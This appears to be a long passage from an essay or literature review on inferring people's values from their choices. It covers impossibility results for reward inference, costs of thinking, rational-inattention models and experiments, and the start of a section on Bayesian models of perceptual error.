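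An appendix describes a poker hand in which a reward function and its exact opposite are both plausible for a human. Alice holds a full house that only one unlikely hand could beat, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want to win his money and trust the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the winning cards. The call fits both explanations. The appendix suggests looking at how Alice decides, since she would rely on the cards in the first case and on Bob's manner in the second. Process tracing tries to collect this kind of evidence.

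People judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how they are likely to err, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. An AI system would need some of these assumptions too.

Resource-rational analysis seems like a good source of such assumptions, because it predicts which mistakes a mind with given limits will make. The authors grant that it could in theory supply expectations about human planners, but they think doing so in practice would be extremely difficult. They also object that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's goals, which they are not. I think the objection is sound against a modeler who explains a bias by its usefulness to our ancestors. It is weaker against one who measures a person's limits directly,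 as Lieder and Griffiths recommend, and pays the person for correct answers, because that modeler needs no assumptions about evolution's goals.

### A cost can excuse anything

A similar impossibility result holds for costs. Let $\pi$ be any behavior, and let $R$ be any reward function with values between $-1$ and $1$. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the value $V_R$ of a policy lies between $-1/(1-\gamma)$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so changing policies can never gain the agent more than $2/(1-\gamma)$. Now define a cost of computation for every policy $\pi'$:

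$$C(\pi') = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \pi' = \pi \\ M & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{with } M > \frac{2}{1-\gamma}$$

Then $V_R(\pi) - C(\pi)$ is greater than $V_R(\pi') - C(\pi')$ for every other policy $\pi'$, because no gain in reward can make up for $M$. So $\pi$ is resource-rational whatever $R$ is. For the commuter, this means assuming that taking the slow road on exactly 27% of days takes no thought and any other pattern takes an enormous amount, which would explain her choices whatever she feels about driving.

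The sign flip carries over as well. Suppose a reward function $R$ and a cost $C$ explain some behavior, and let $V^{*}$ be the highest value any policy can reach under $R$. Replace $R$ with $-R$ and $C$ with

$$C'(\pi') = C(\pi') + 2\,[V^{*} - V_R(\pi')]$$

The new total, $-V_R(\pi') - C'(\pi')$, equals the old total minus a constant, so the same policy is still best. This commuter wants long drives, but each one takes twice as much effort as it is worth to her.

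These aren't costs of thinking in any ordinary sense, because they depend on what she ends up doing and not on how much thought it took. This makes Davis and Marcus's complaint about unrestricted constraints precise. If we allow any planner, a cost of thinking can't make values harder to infer, because every reward function already fits the behavior. The cost can matter only in a model that restricts how people reason, and economists have worked out restrictions on the cost of attention under which some of the lost information can be recovered.

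### The commuter's three explanations

Suppose the fast road saves the commuter 10 minutes when it is clear and nothing when it jams. She believes it is clear with probability $q$, and a minute is worth $w$ dollars to her. Left to itself, her hand on the wheel picks a road by the equivalent of a coin toss, and steering away from this fifty-fifty default takes effort. The effort costs her $L$ dollars per *nat*, a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. If she takes the fast road on a share $x$ of days, her average daily payoff compared with always taking the slow road is

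$$10\,q\,w\,x \;-\; L\Big[x \ln\frac{x}{1/2} + (1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1/2}\Big]$$

The bracket measures how far her choices are from a coin toss. It is zero when $x = 1/2$ and rises to about 0.69 nats when she always takes the same road. Setting the derivative to zero gives her best share:

$$\ln\frac{x}{1-x} = \frac{10\,q\,w}{L}$$

This is softmax choice again, with $L$ in place of $\sigma$. A modeler who already uses softmax with an unknown scale therefore adds no unknown by interpreting the scale as a cost. The cost adds one only if the modeler would otherwise have treated the scale as known.

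She errs because always taking the fast road would require more effort than it is worth. With $q = 1$, $w = 1$ and $L = 10$, taking it on 73% of days gains her 2.31 dollars a day compared with tossing a coin, and costs 1.11 dollars in effort. Always taking it would gain 5 dollars and cost 6.93.

At 73% the left side of the formula equals 1, so any combination with $10qw = L$ fits. Here are some of them:

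| Her belief that the fast road is clear ($q$) | Value of a minute ($w$) | Cost of thinking per nat ($L$) | Most she would pay for a sure 10-minute saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 dollar | 10 dollars | 10 dollars |
| 1 | 2 dollars | 20 dollars | 20 dollars |
| 0.5 | 2 dollars | 10 dollars | 20 dollars |

If driving and thinking were all she cared about, the top two rows would describe the same person in different units. Zeng, Hong and Garcia (2024), in *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space*, use the same kind of cost for sequences of decisions and set its scale to 1, because dividing everything by the scale changes no choice. But once money enters, the difference is real. A city that wants to know whether drivers would pay a 15-dollar toll for a faster route needs to know which row it is dealing with. The bottom row raises a different problem,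 because if the road is in fact always clear, this commuter has a false belief and the others don't. (Perception researchers meet a similar tie, between what people expect to see and how much they mind each kind of error.)

In this model, treating the cost of thinking as a free parameter makes her values harder to infer. If the observer knows that $L$ is 10 dollars, then $w = 1/q$, and since $q$ can't exceed 1, he learns that a minute is worth at least a dollar to her. If he doesn't know $L$, he learns only that a minute is worth something. Watching her on days when the fast road saves 20 minutes wouldn't help, because $w$ and $L$ still enter only as a ratio. A cash bonus or a disclosure of the true traffic figures could distinguish between the parameter values that fit her choices equally well.

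### One cost for several choices

An observer might instead watch the commuter choose between two parking garages, one of which is 20 dollars cheaper. Suppose she picks the cheaper one 98% of the time, so the log-odds are 4. The observer knows that the better choice saves her 20 dollars, so her cost of thinking must be $20/4 = 5$ dollars per nat. If the same cost applies to roads, then $10qw = 5$, and a minute is worth at least 50 cents to her. If she also has the traffic right, it is worth exactly 50 cents.

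A cost of thinking that stays the same across tasks narrows the range of values that could explain a person's choices. If the cost can differ from task to task, each new task adds one observation but two unknowns, the value of the better option and the cost of finding it. With a shared cost, each new task adds only the first of these unknowns, and a task with known payoffs adds none.

But the assumption of a single cost of thinking can be false. Garages post their prices at the entrance, while predicting traffic takes work. Suppose thinking costs her 5 dollars per nat for garages and 20 for roads, and she values a minute at 2 dollars. She will still choose the cheaper garage 98% of the time and the fast road 73% of the time. An observer who assumes one cost, or who treats all her errors as equally noisy, will conclude that she values a minute at 50 cents, a quarter of the true value. This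 answer is precise but wrong, whereas a model that lets the two costs differ would leave the value of a minute undetermined.

### Testing a limited planner on mazes, colors and chess

The hopeful view is that a realistic model of limited thinking can explain choices that no set of values could explain if people planned perfectly. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) gives the example of a traveler in a maze with a blue star and an orange star. When only the blue star is there, the traveler walks to it. When both are there and the route to orange is easy to find, the traveler goes to orange. When the route to orange is harder to find but no longer, the traveler goes to blue. No pair of values for the stars makes all three routes optimal, but a traveler who prefers orange and looks only a few steps ahead would take all of them.

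This works because both parts of the explanation are restricted. Reward comes only from reaching a star, and the planner is a particular search procedure with one adjustable number, its *budget* $\beta$, which is how many steps it runs. If every step could have its own reward, we could explain the routes by saying the traveler wanted to take exactly those routes, like Armstrong and Mindermann's commuter, who wants exactly what she does. False beliefs could also produce the three routes, for example if the traveler wrongly thought the harder passage was a dead end.

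To fit the model, the authors average over the budgets an agent might have used:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_{\beta} P(\beta \mid \text{group})\; \pi(a \mid s; R, \beta)$$

A group can be players of similar skill or games of similar difficulty. Running the search separately for every budget would usually take too long, so the method uses *anytime algorithms*, which can stop at any step and still give an answer. One run up to the largest budget then also gives the answers for all the smaller ones.

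They tried this on three tasks. In the maze task, simulated agents chose among five exits. In the color game, which used data from 948 games between people, a person described one of three color patches and the model guessed which one she meant. In chess, the model predicted the next move of human players online. The rival models assumed noisy choice, except in chess, where the rival adjusted how much players rely on their first instinct about a move. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

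| Task | How the players were grouped | Rival model | Latent budget model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | By simulated agent | 20 | 44 |
| Color game | By skill | 83.9 | 84.0 |
| Color game | By difficulty | 83.5 | 82.7 |
| Chess | By player's rating | 43.77 | 44.17 |
| Chess | By time allowed | 43.61 | 44.15 |

The budget model does clearly better only in the maze, where Jacob and colleagues generated the data from the model itself. It recovered the agents' budgets almost perfectly, while the noise model showed no significant differences among agents who looked anywhere from 1 to 20 steps ahead. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining prediction errors entirely to errors in the estimated values of the exits, though some misses were unavoidable because the simulated agents chose by softmax, which is partly random. This limits the model's usefulness for inferring values, since it estimated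 the agents' limits better than their values.

The color game is the best test with people, because the experimenters know which patch the speaker meant. Modeling the speaker's budget hardly helps, and when games are grouped by difficulty, the budget model does slightly worse than a model with no such reasoning, which scores 83.3. The estimated budgets still make sense, since the weakest players are estimated to describe colors literally, while stronger ones sometimes also consider how a listener might misunderstand them.

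In chess we already know the goal, since everyone wants to win. The chess study first estimated how players value positions from about six million moves, then estimated their computation budgets from a smaller set. The estimated budgets rise with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed. This is good evidence that we can learn something about people's limits when we already know their aims, but weak evidence that we can learn both at once.

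A budget also differs from a cost because it describes how far a player looked ahead without explaining why she stopped there. The model fits each group's budgets separately, but on the resource-rational account, one underlying cost should explain how budgets change with stronger opponents and more time on the clock. Fitting that cost directly would leave fewer free parameters and test the theory more strictly.

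### Adding other kinds of mistakes

People's mistakes don't all come from short searches, so a realistic observer has to consider several explanations together. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) presents a program that jointly infers a person's preferences, beliefs, level of noise and a bias called *hyperbolic discounting*. Someone with this bias prefers 100 dollars today to 110 tomorrow, but prefers 110 in 31 days to 100 in 30 days. On the thirtieth day, she changes her mind. A "naive" person doesn't foresee this, while a "sophisticated" one does and arranges her life to avoid temptation.

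The program is given the paths that simulated people take to restaurants on a small map. One person walks toward a vegetarian café, passes a donut store and goes in. Another takes a long detour to the café that avoids the donut store. She may be a sophisticated person avoiding temptation, or she may have set out for a noodle shop on that route without knowing it was closed. If she thought the shop was open, she probably likes noodles a lot, but if she knew it was closed, the detour is no evidence of whether she likes them. The program gives each explanation a probability, starting from equal prior weight across a bounded range of preferences, beliefs and biases.

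In one test, an inference method that allows for hyperbolic discounting was given data on someone who visited the donut store twice and the café once. It estimated a 59% probability that she prefers the café, on the view that she knows she is easily tempted and has to plan around it. Without hyperbolic discounting, the same method infers that she prefers donuts and treats the café visit as noise. Adding one more kind of mistake therefore reversed the conclusion about her values and left it rather uncertain.

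Evans and colleagues tested whether the reversal was an improvement by comparing it with the judgments of 50 people who saw the same visits. 54% of them thought she preferred the café, give or take seven points, which is close to an even split. Stronger evidence comes from asking other participants to explain single walks in their own words. For each walk, the program and the participants agreed on the three most plausible explanations. False beliefs and plain preferences ranked above temptation, partly because temptation explains a walk only if the person's liking for the café and for donuts falls in a narrow range. Bayesian inference automatically gives less probability to explanations that need such fine-tuning, so it can favor one account when several fit.

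That agreement shows that the program's assumptions match the ones people make about each other, but not that those assumptions are true, and its authors want future work to find a better standard than human judgment. Armstrong and Mindermann would presumably say that the program succeeds because someone built the right assumptions into its list of possible mistakes and the range of values it considers. I agree, but I don't think this counts against the program as long as everyone can see the assumptions.

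### Fixing some of the unknowns

Rawat and Rust describe several ways to make such problems solvable. One is to treat the reward as known, as with the tennis servers, but even there the analysts also had to restrict the form of the servers' beliefs. If the cost of thinking is also unknown, beliefs become harder to infer. Even if we know how much a commuter values her time, she might be well informed and careless, or misinformed and careful, and we can't tell which without knowing something about how hard she finds it to think.

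Analysts can also assume that beliefs are correct and fix the reward of one action in every state. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serialized fiction readers in which Lee and colleagues set the reward for quitting the story to zero. Zero is plausible in this case, but a wrong value would be hard to detect, because the model would still fit the observed choices perfectly even as it made wrong predictions about new situations.

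A third approach is to watch the same agent in different environments. Cao and colleagues proved that two environments with sufficiently different dynamics can reveal an agent's rewards up to a constant, but the proof covers only agents who plan well by the softmax standard. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that without restrictions on how a person plans, even knowing what they would do in every situation doesn't determine their rewards.

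We can sometimes predict people's behavior without identifying their values. Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues showing that some predictions are the same under every explanation that fits the data. For example, suppose a new lane doubles the saving on clear days from 10 minutes to 20, and the commuter learns this but doesn't change her mind about how often the road jams. All three commuters in the table will then take the fast road on 88% of days, so a planner who only needs to forecast traffic can ignore the differences between them. But those differences matter to a planner deciding whether the lane is worth building. If the road is always clear, the lane is worth about 8 dollars a day to the commuter who values a minute at one dollar, about 16 to the one who values a minute at two dollars and knows the road is clear, and about 18 to the one who wrongly expects jams.

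## What do random choices reveal about utilities and the cost of attention?

The city with the toll lane could not work out what a minute is worth to its drivers, because their choices depend only on the ratio between that value and the cost of thinking. The same problem arises in *rational inattention*, the economic theory in which people decide how much costly information to take in before choosing. Christopher Sims proposed it in papers of 1998 and 2003 to explain why people and firms react slowly to economic news even when nothing stops them from adjusting at once. He argued that they can process only so much information and have to choose which information to process.

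The chooser starts with a prior, which is what she believes about the world before she investigates. She decides what to find out, which takes time and effort, and then chooses the option that looks best given what she learned. Suppose the commuter knows that the highway is faster on half of all days and the river road is faster on the other half. Each morning she can glance at the sky, listen to the radio or study a map for ten minutes. She would learn the most from the map, but studying it would also take the most effort.

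An analyst who only counts how often a commuter takes each road learns very little about her. If the highway is faster on half of the days, a commuter who always picks the faster road takes the highway half the time, and so does one who tosses a coin. To tell them apart, the analyst needs *state-dependent choice data*, the probability of each choice in each true state of the world. If a commuter takes the highway on 73% of the days when it is faster and on 27% of the days when it is slower, she must have learned something about the traffic, though not everything.

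### Why a Shannon cost gives softmax choice

Sims measured information by *mutual information*, a quantity from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Here it measures how much a person's choice depends on the true state. It is zero if she chooses the same way whatever the state, and largest if her choice always matches the state. Let $\mu(\omega)$ be the prior probability of state $\omega$, $p(a \mid \omega)$ the probability that she takes action $a$ in that state, and $p(a)$ her average probability of taking $a$ across all states. With a cost of $L$ per nat, she solves

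$$\max_{p}\; \sum_\omega \mu(\omega) \sum_a p(a \mid \omega)\, u(a,\omega) \;-\; L \sum_\omega \mu(\omega) \sum_a p(a \mid \omega) \ln \frac{p(a \mid \omega)}{p(a)}$$

Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay solved this problem for choices among separate options in 2015. Suppose she takes action $a$ slightly more often in state $\omega$. Per unit of probability, she gains $\mu(\omega)\,u(a,\omega)$ in utility and pays $\mu(\omega)\,L \ln[p(a \mid \omega)/p(a)]$ in extra attention. At the best policy, the gain minus the payment must be the same for every action she uses in that state, since otherwise she could do better by shifting some probability from one action to another. So $u(a,\omega) - L \ln[p(a \mid \omega)/p(a)]$ equals a number that depends only on the state. Solving for $p(a \mid \omega)$, and using the fact that the probabilities add up to one, gives

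$$p(a \mid \omega) = \frac{p(a)\, e^{u(a,\omega)/L}}{\sum_b p(b)\, e^{u(b,\omega)/L}}$$

This is softmax choice, which economists call logit, with each action weighted by $p(a)$, the average probability that she takes it. A higher weight makes an action more likely in every state. Some weights can be zero, and she never considers those actions.

The formula resembles the coin-toss model of the previous section, but they make different predictions about a commuter who knows that the highway is always faster. In the coin-toss model she still sometimes takes the slow road, whereas with Shannon's cost she never does, because she can choose correctly without learning anything more.

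When each road is faster half the time and the correct choice earns a prize $\pi$, the two weights are equal and cancel, so her accuracy is $e^{\pi/L}/(e^{\pi/L}+1)$.

| Prize | Cost per nat | Accuracy | Information (nats) | Total cost of attention | Expected prize minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 88% | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 1 | 88% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.43 |

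Doubling the prize changes her accuracy exactly as much as halving the cost per unit of information does. Halving that cost also raises her total attention cost from 0.11 to 0.16, because she acquires three times as much information.

### Testing the theory without assuming a cost formula

Researchers can test whether people allocate attention rationally without assuming that the cost of attention follows Shannon's formula. *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2014) develops a test that covers many models of costly information, including ones in which people search step by step. The analyst needs state-dependent choice data and has to know the utilities, for example because an experimenter set the prizes. To pass the test, the data must meet two conditions.

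*No improving action switches.* Take all the occasions on which the person chose $a$. She could not have done better by choosing some other action $b$ on every one of them:

$$\sum_\omega P(a,\omega)\,u(a,\omega) \;\ge\; \sum_\omega P(a,\omega)\,u(b,\omega) \quad \text{for every } b, \qquad P(a,\omega) = \mu(\omega)\,p(a \mid \omega)$$

The commuter violates this if the highway is the faster road on only 40% of the days she takes it. On the mornings when what she noticed led her to take the highway, she should have taken the river road instead.

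*No improving attention cycles.* Suppose she faces two problems, $A_1$ and $A_2$, and her choices in them are $P_1$ and $P_2$. Let $G(A,P)$ be the most that someone could earn in problem $A$ using the information that choices $P$ reveal. Swapping her information between the problems must not raise her total earnings:

$$G(A_1,P_1) + G(A_2,P_2) \;\ge\; G(A_1,P_2) + G(A_2,P_1)$$

If $C(P)$ is the cost of information $P$, then choosing $P_1$ in the first problem means that $G(A_1,P_1)-C(P_1)$ is at least $G(A_1,P_2)-C(P_2)$, and choosing $P_2$ in the second means that $G(A_2,P_2)-C(P_2)$ is at least $G(A_2,P_1)-C(P_1)$. Adding the two inequalities cancels the costs, so swapping the information between the problems cannot raise the total of $G$. With more than two problems, the same must hold for every way of passing the information around in a circle. In the road example, the condition only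 requires that she be no less accurate when the prize is higher.

If the data pass, some cost of attention explains them, and the analyst can put bounds on that cost. Suppose she is right 73% of the time for a prize of 1 and 88% of the time for a prize of 2. With the smaller prize, attending closely enough to be right 88% of the time would have earned her 0.15 more on average. She didn't do so, which means the extra attention costs her at least 0.15. With the larger prize, the same gain in accuracy was worth 0.30 and she did attend more closely, so the extra attention costs her at most 0.30. (With Shannon's cost at 1 per nat, it costs 0.22.) Both bounds are in units of the prize, so if she values the prize twice as much as the analyst thinks, both bounds should be twice as large.

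With many different prizes the bounds close in on a single number. Caplin, Csaba and colleagues (2018), in *Rational Inattention, Competitive Supply, and Psychometrics*, get there through an analogy with a competitive firm. A firm produces until one more unit costs as much as it sells for, so an economist can work out its costs from how much it supplies at each price. In their version the prize $\pi$ is the price, and the output is $\bar U(\pi)$, the expected utility she earns per unit of prize, which in the road example is just her accuracy. The cost of attention at prize $\pi$ is

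$$C = \pi\,\bar U(\pi) - \int_0^{\pi} \bar U(t)\,dt$$

The integral equals her expected prize minus the cost of attention. For a prize of 2, that cost is 1.76 − 1.43 = 0.33, as in the table. A second person might also reach 88% accuracy at that prize but do hardly better than chance at smaller ones. The same accuracy then costs the second person more, but judging both people by their final decisions would hide the difference. An analyst who has seen only the prizes 1 and 2, and assumes that guessing is free, can conclude that 88% accuracy costs between 0.15 and 0.53.

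Caplin and colleagues tried the method on a perceptual task, varying both its difficulty and the prize. The choices passed simple tests of the theory, and the estimated costs of attention were highly correlated with how long people took to decide. This is encouraging because decision time is a measure of effort that the cost formula does not use. But participants also spent a fair amount of time when there was no prize. The theory treats the accuracy they reach without a prize as costless, although they may have been working out of pride or interest, which would be a part of their utility that the experimenter did not set.

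Preferences between menus can also reveal the cost of attention. *Posterior-Separable Costs and Menu Preferences* (de Oliveira and Mensch, 2026) restates a 2017 theorem about people who choose between menus, knowing that they can study the options before picking one. If the analyst knows their utilities, these preferences determine the cost of information uniquely. In the first row of the table, the commuter's choices earn her 0.73 on average, but the freedom to choose a road each morning is worth only 0.62 to her because attention costs her 0.11.

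### Counting red balls

*Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2018) reports the fullest laboratory test. Students at New York University and Columbia saw a screen with 100 red and blue balls and chose among actions whose payoffs depended on the number of red balls, which was the state of the world. They knew in advance how likely each number was. They had no time limit, so anyone could count the balls and always be right, and a very small number of them did. Hurrying did not let anyone go home early, because everyone had to stay until the last person finished. The other students' mistakes therefore came from unwillingness to make the effort. Each student faced the same problem 50 to 75 times, with the balls rearranged each time, which gave the experimenters state-dependent choice data for every person.

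In several of the experiments, the students earned points that raised their chance of winning a cash prize. Someone who maximizes expected utility would value each additional point equally, but not each additional dollar, so the experimenters knew the students' utilities up to scale.

One experiment offered students 5, 40, 70 or 95 points for telling whether there were 49 or 51 red balls. The pooled data supported both conditions, and 81% of students showed no significant violation of either. The students did respond to larger prizes, which rules out an early version of the theory in which each person's attention is free up to a fixed limit that no reward can raise. Dean and Neligh acknowledge that the experiment is a weak test of the two conditions. A student passes by doing better than chance and not getting worse as the prize grows, so someone whose attention never changes can pass too.

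Another experiment was designed to detect such people. Students first chose between a safe option, which paid 50 points whether the screen showed 49 or 51 red balls, and a second option, which in one version paid 40 points for 49 red balls and 55 for 51. Studying the screen was hardly worth it. The experimenters then added a third option, which paid 100 points for 49 red balls and nothing for 51. This made it worth finding out the number, and students who found 51 had good reason to pick the second option. For someone with a Shannon cost of 12 points per nat, the formula predicts that she never picks the second option when there are only two, and picks it 99% of the time in the 51-ball state once the third is added.

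If attention is fixed, a new option can only take choices away from the old ones. The same is true if people know exactly what they are getting and choose differently from day to day because their tastes vary, as in the economists' reading of softmax. Dean and Neligh found that the students strongly violated this rule, in broadly the way that rational inattention predicts. This is the best evidence in the study that people adjust how much they learn.

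The Shannon formula did much worse than the general theory. Its only free number is the student's cost of attention, so her accuracy at one prize fixes her accuracy at all the others. If she is right 60% of the time for 5 points, the formula predicts that she will be right 96% of the time for 40 points and practically always for 95. The students' accuracy typically rose less than that as the prize grew. An analyst who relied on the formula would therefore misjudge how much people value the prizes. Suppose a student is right 60% of the time for 5 points but only 75% of the time for 40. If the analyst estimated her cost from the small prize, he would conclude that the large one was worth between 13 and 14 points to her, about a third of its real value.

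The formula also implies that all states with the same payoffs are equally easy to handle. In another experiment, one action paid 10 dollars if the number of red balls was in the lower half of a range, and the other paid 10 dollars if it was in the upper half. With Shannon's cost, a student should do as well with 51 red balls as with 60. But the students found it much easier to tell 60 from 50 than to tell 51 from 50.

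Dean and Neligh got the best fit from models in which nearby states are harder to tell apart and accuracy responds more flexibly to incentives. The journal version (2023) reaches the same conclusion. Students differed a great deal in their attention costs, so an estimate for the average student would describe any particular student poorly.

### When nobody knows the utilities

Experimenters know the reward for a correct answer, but an observer of commuters, voters or shoppers usually has to infer their preferences as well as their attention costs. In *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2017) proved that for every attention cost in a broad class, a model of fully informed people with varying tastes produces the same choice probabilities, and vice versa. The observer therefore can't tell the two explanations apart from choice probabilities alone. Matějka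 and McKay's result is the special case that links Shannon's cost to softmax. Other costs in the class allow learning about one option to teach a person something about similar ones, and they match models in which tastes for similar options are correlated.

This is consistent with the experiment with the third option, which ruled out varying tastes. In the softmax formula, the weight $p(a)$ has the same effect as adding $L \ln p(a)$ to the utility of action $a$, and this added term changes when the menu changes. A model with informed people and varying tastes can match the choices from each menu separately, but to match both, it would have to assume that adding a new option made the old ones better or worse.

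*Predicting Choice from Information Costs* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2023) supposes that the analyst knows the cost of information exactly and knows nothing about the utilities. With one menu, almost anything a person does is then consistent with the theory. Whatever pattern of choices she could produce at a finite cost, there is another as close to it as one likes that is optimal for some utility function. The softmax formula makes it easy to see why, because the analyst can turn it around:

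$$u(a,\omega) - u(b,\omega) = L\left[\ln\frac{p(a \mid \omega)}{p(b \mid \omega)} - \ln\frac{p(a)}{p(b)}\right]$$

As long as a person sometimes takes each action in each state, an analyst can find utilities that fit her choices. If a commuter picks the faster road 73% of the time and information costs her 10 dollars per nat, she must value the faster road at 10 dollars more than the slower one. If she picked it 60% of the time, the difference would be about 4 dollars. Since the analyst can find utilities for any such choices, finding them doesn't test the theory, but if he has independent reasons to trust the theory, he can infer what she wants.

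Choices from several menus can test the assumed cost of attention. Lipnowski and Ravid show that for many smooth cost functions, a person's choices from a large menu determine how she should choose from every smaller one. Someone who has watched the commuter choose among two roads and a train can predict what she will do when the train isn't running. If the prediction fails, either the assumed cost is wrong or her utilities changed. More menus still don't fix the scale, which requires a choice with a known cash value, like the one between the parking garages.

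Researchers can also avoid assumptions about attention altogether. Gualdani and Sinha (2020), in *Identification and Inference in Discrete Choice Models with Imperfect Information*, allow each person to have any information at all and require only that she use it sensibly. As a result, the data yield a range of possible preferences instead of a single answer. They applied the method to the 2017 election in the United Kingdom, where voters may know where parties stand on famous issues but not on technical ones. Assuming that voters knew everything, or nothing, about the less familiar issues led to several conclusions about what voters wanted. Those conclusions no longer clearly held when the analysis left open what voters knew.

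### Estimating values from the difficulty of learning

To get a single answer, an analyst needs something that makes learning easier or harder without changing what people want. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (Wang, 2026) uses job postings on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Some postings state exactly what the work is and how much there is, while others are vague, so a worker reading them doesn't know how unpleasant the task will be for her.

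Wang's method also needs the pay to vary. If workers cannot learn about a task, they all judge it by what such tasks are like on average, so as the pay rises they all switch from refusing to accepting at the same wage. If learning is free, each worker accepts once the pay makes up for her own dislike of the task, so the switch is spread over many wages. How sharply acceptance rises with pay is therefore evidence about the cost of learning, and the spread that remains when learning is nearly free reflects real differences in taste. Wang proves that, under the model's assumptions, the two kinds of variation together recover the value of pay, the cost of information and the whole distribution of tastes, without assuming a particular shape for any distribution.

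The estimated cost of information is close to zero for the clear postings. The table shows the model's predictions if all postings became easier to understand. The last column measures how strongly acceptance responds to pay, as an elasticity over a doubling of pay.

| Cost of information | Average probability of taking a task | Wage elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 2.62% | 0.287 |
| Halved | 8.90% | 0.068 |
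| Zero | 12.87% | 0.037 |

Wang estimates that about one worker in eight would want these jobs at the going rate, but most of them turn the jobs down because they can't easily tell what they would be getting. An analyst who assumed that workers were fully informed would conclude from the 2.62% that almost nobody wants the jobs. Wang's figures are model predictions, and nobody has observed what happens when all postings become clear. They also depend on Shannon's cost, which the red-ball experiments contradict, and on the assumption that clear and vague postings offer equally attractive work, which may be false if employers with dull tasks write vaguer descriptions.

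Vague postings also suggest that people may face more than one cost of attention. Someone buying health insurance has to learn what each plan covers and which illnesses she is likely to get, and clearer brochures help only with the first. *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (Engh, 2025) gives each kind of learning its own cost, which adds one parameter to the standard model. An analyst can estimate that parameter when a new plan enters the market without changing how visible two older plans are relative to each other. In the model, the odds of choosing one older plan over the other then shift in each state of the buyer's health by a fixed fraction of their overall shift. That fraction measures how much of the difficulty lies in understanding the plans.

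### Where beliefs come in

Wang's workers don't know how much they will dislike a particular task, but they know exactly how such dislikes are distributed. The standard model likewise assumes rational expectations, so the chooser's prior is always correct.

If the prior is wrong, the analyst can mistake a false belief for a high cost of attention. Suppose the commuter thinks that the highway is faster on 80% of days, when it is actually faster on 50%, and that the prize and the cost per nat are both 1. At that cost, checking the traffic is worthwhile only if she is less than 73% sure which route is faster, so she takes the highway every day and is wrong half the time. An analyst who assumes that her prior is correct concludes that she starts out at 50% and still learns nothing, which by the Shannon formula requires an infinite cost of attention. Her cost is actually the same as in the first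 row of the table, and if she knew the true frequency, she would be right 73% of the time.

Caplin and Dean's first condition, on switching actions, can expose some false priors. Dean and Neligh told students that one state had a probability of 50%, 60%, 75% or 85%, and paid 10 dollars for naming the right state. A student who ignored the 85%, treated the states as equally likely, and read the screen correctly 75% of the time would be right only about 35% of the time when she named the rarer state. She would earn more by always naming the common one. Few students made this mistake, which is evidence that they took in the probabilities they were told. But the experimenters could check this only because they had set the probabilities themselves, and they still could not rule out that some students had missed the changes in them.

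Separating utilities from the cost of attention is harder outside the laboratory. Caplin and colleagues discuss the finding that low-income families seem to care less than richer ones about academic results when choosing a school. When researchers gave parents the test scores directly, significantly more of them chose higher-scoring schools, so at least part of the difference came from a lack of information rather than from different values. But like the roadside sign with live travel times, the scores could have worked either by correcting false beliefs or by saving parents the trouble of looking them up.

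Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, ask how much an analyst can recover when people's prior is unknown and may be wrong. If people with the same recorded characteristics are alike in every way that matters, and those characteristics vary enough, the analyst can recover everything, including the prior. If people also differ in unrecorded ways, as real commuters surely do, the analyst can recover the prior only by assuming that it is close to the truth, but can still learn how the recorded characteristics affect payoffs, beliefs and costs. These results are stronger than the general impossibility proof for unrestricted planners might suggest because they assume, as the proof does not, that everyone follows the same Shannon model and that the recorded characteristics enter it in a simple additive way.

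Another approach is to test whether beliefs are accurate instead of assuming it. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, derives a statistical test of whether decision-makers such as judges and doctors make systematic mistakes in predicting outcomes, when researchers know neither their preferences nor everything they saw. For example, suppose a judge should release a defendant before trial only if the risk of misconduct is below some limit, which the analyst doesn't know. If 40% of the young defendants she released went on to commit misconduct, her limit must be at least 40% if she predicts risk accurately. But if at most 30% of the older defendants she detained would have committed misconduct, her limit must be 30% or lower, so no single limit fits both groups.

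Being too busy to read the files can't explain this. A judge with accurate beliefs who reads very little still knows the average risk among the people she releases, and she would not release a riskier group while detaining a safer one. So if the analyst assumes that she applies the same risk limit to young and old, he can conclude that she misjudges how age relates to risk, however much effort reading takes her. But if she thinks jail does more harm to a 19-year-old, she may set a higher limit for the young, and then her decisions reflect her values. The analyst also has to estimate what the detained defendants would have done if released, for instance from similar people whom more lenient judges released. Even if a single limit fits her decisions, her beliefs may be wrong, because a judge who overestimates everyone's risk equally makes the same decisions as an accurate judge with a lower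 limit.

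## Do perceptual errors come from wrong priors, wrong loss functions or limited precision?

The judge's decisions might reflect a false belief about young defendants or a stronger dislike of jailing them. Perception researchers face the same ambiguity in simpler tasks, such as showing a person a tilted bar for a fraction of a second and asking her to turn a knob until a second bar matches it. Her answers miss by a few degrees, often in the same direction each time. She may expect some tilts more than others, or see some less clearly. When she is unsure what she saw, the best answer also depends on whether she would rather be exactly right as often as possible or avoid being far off.

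The standard model of such tasks is the *Bayesian observer*. (The observer is the person looking at the bar, and the scientist who studies her is the analyst.) It has four steps:

1. The true tilt $\theta$ produces a signal in her brain, $m = F(\theta) + \delta$. The *encoding* $F$ is an increasing function, and $\delta$ is random noise with a bell-shaped distribution and standard deviation $\sigma$.
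2. She combines the signal with her prior $P(\theta)$ by Bayes' rule, which gives a probability for every possible tilt.
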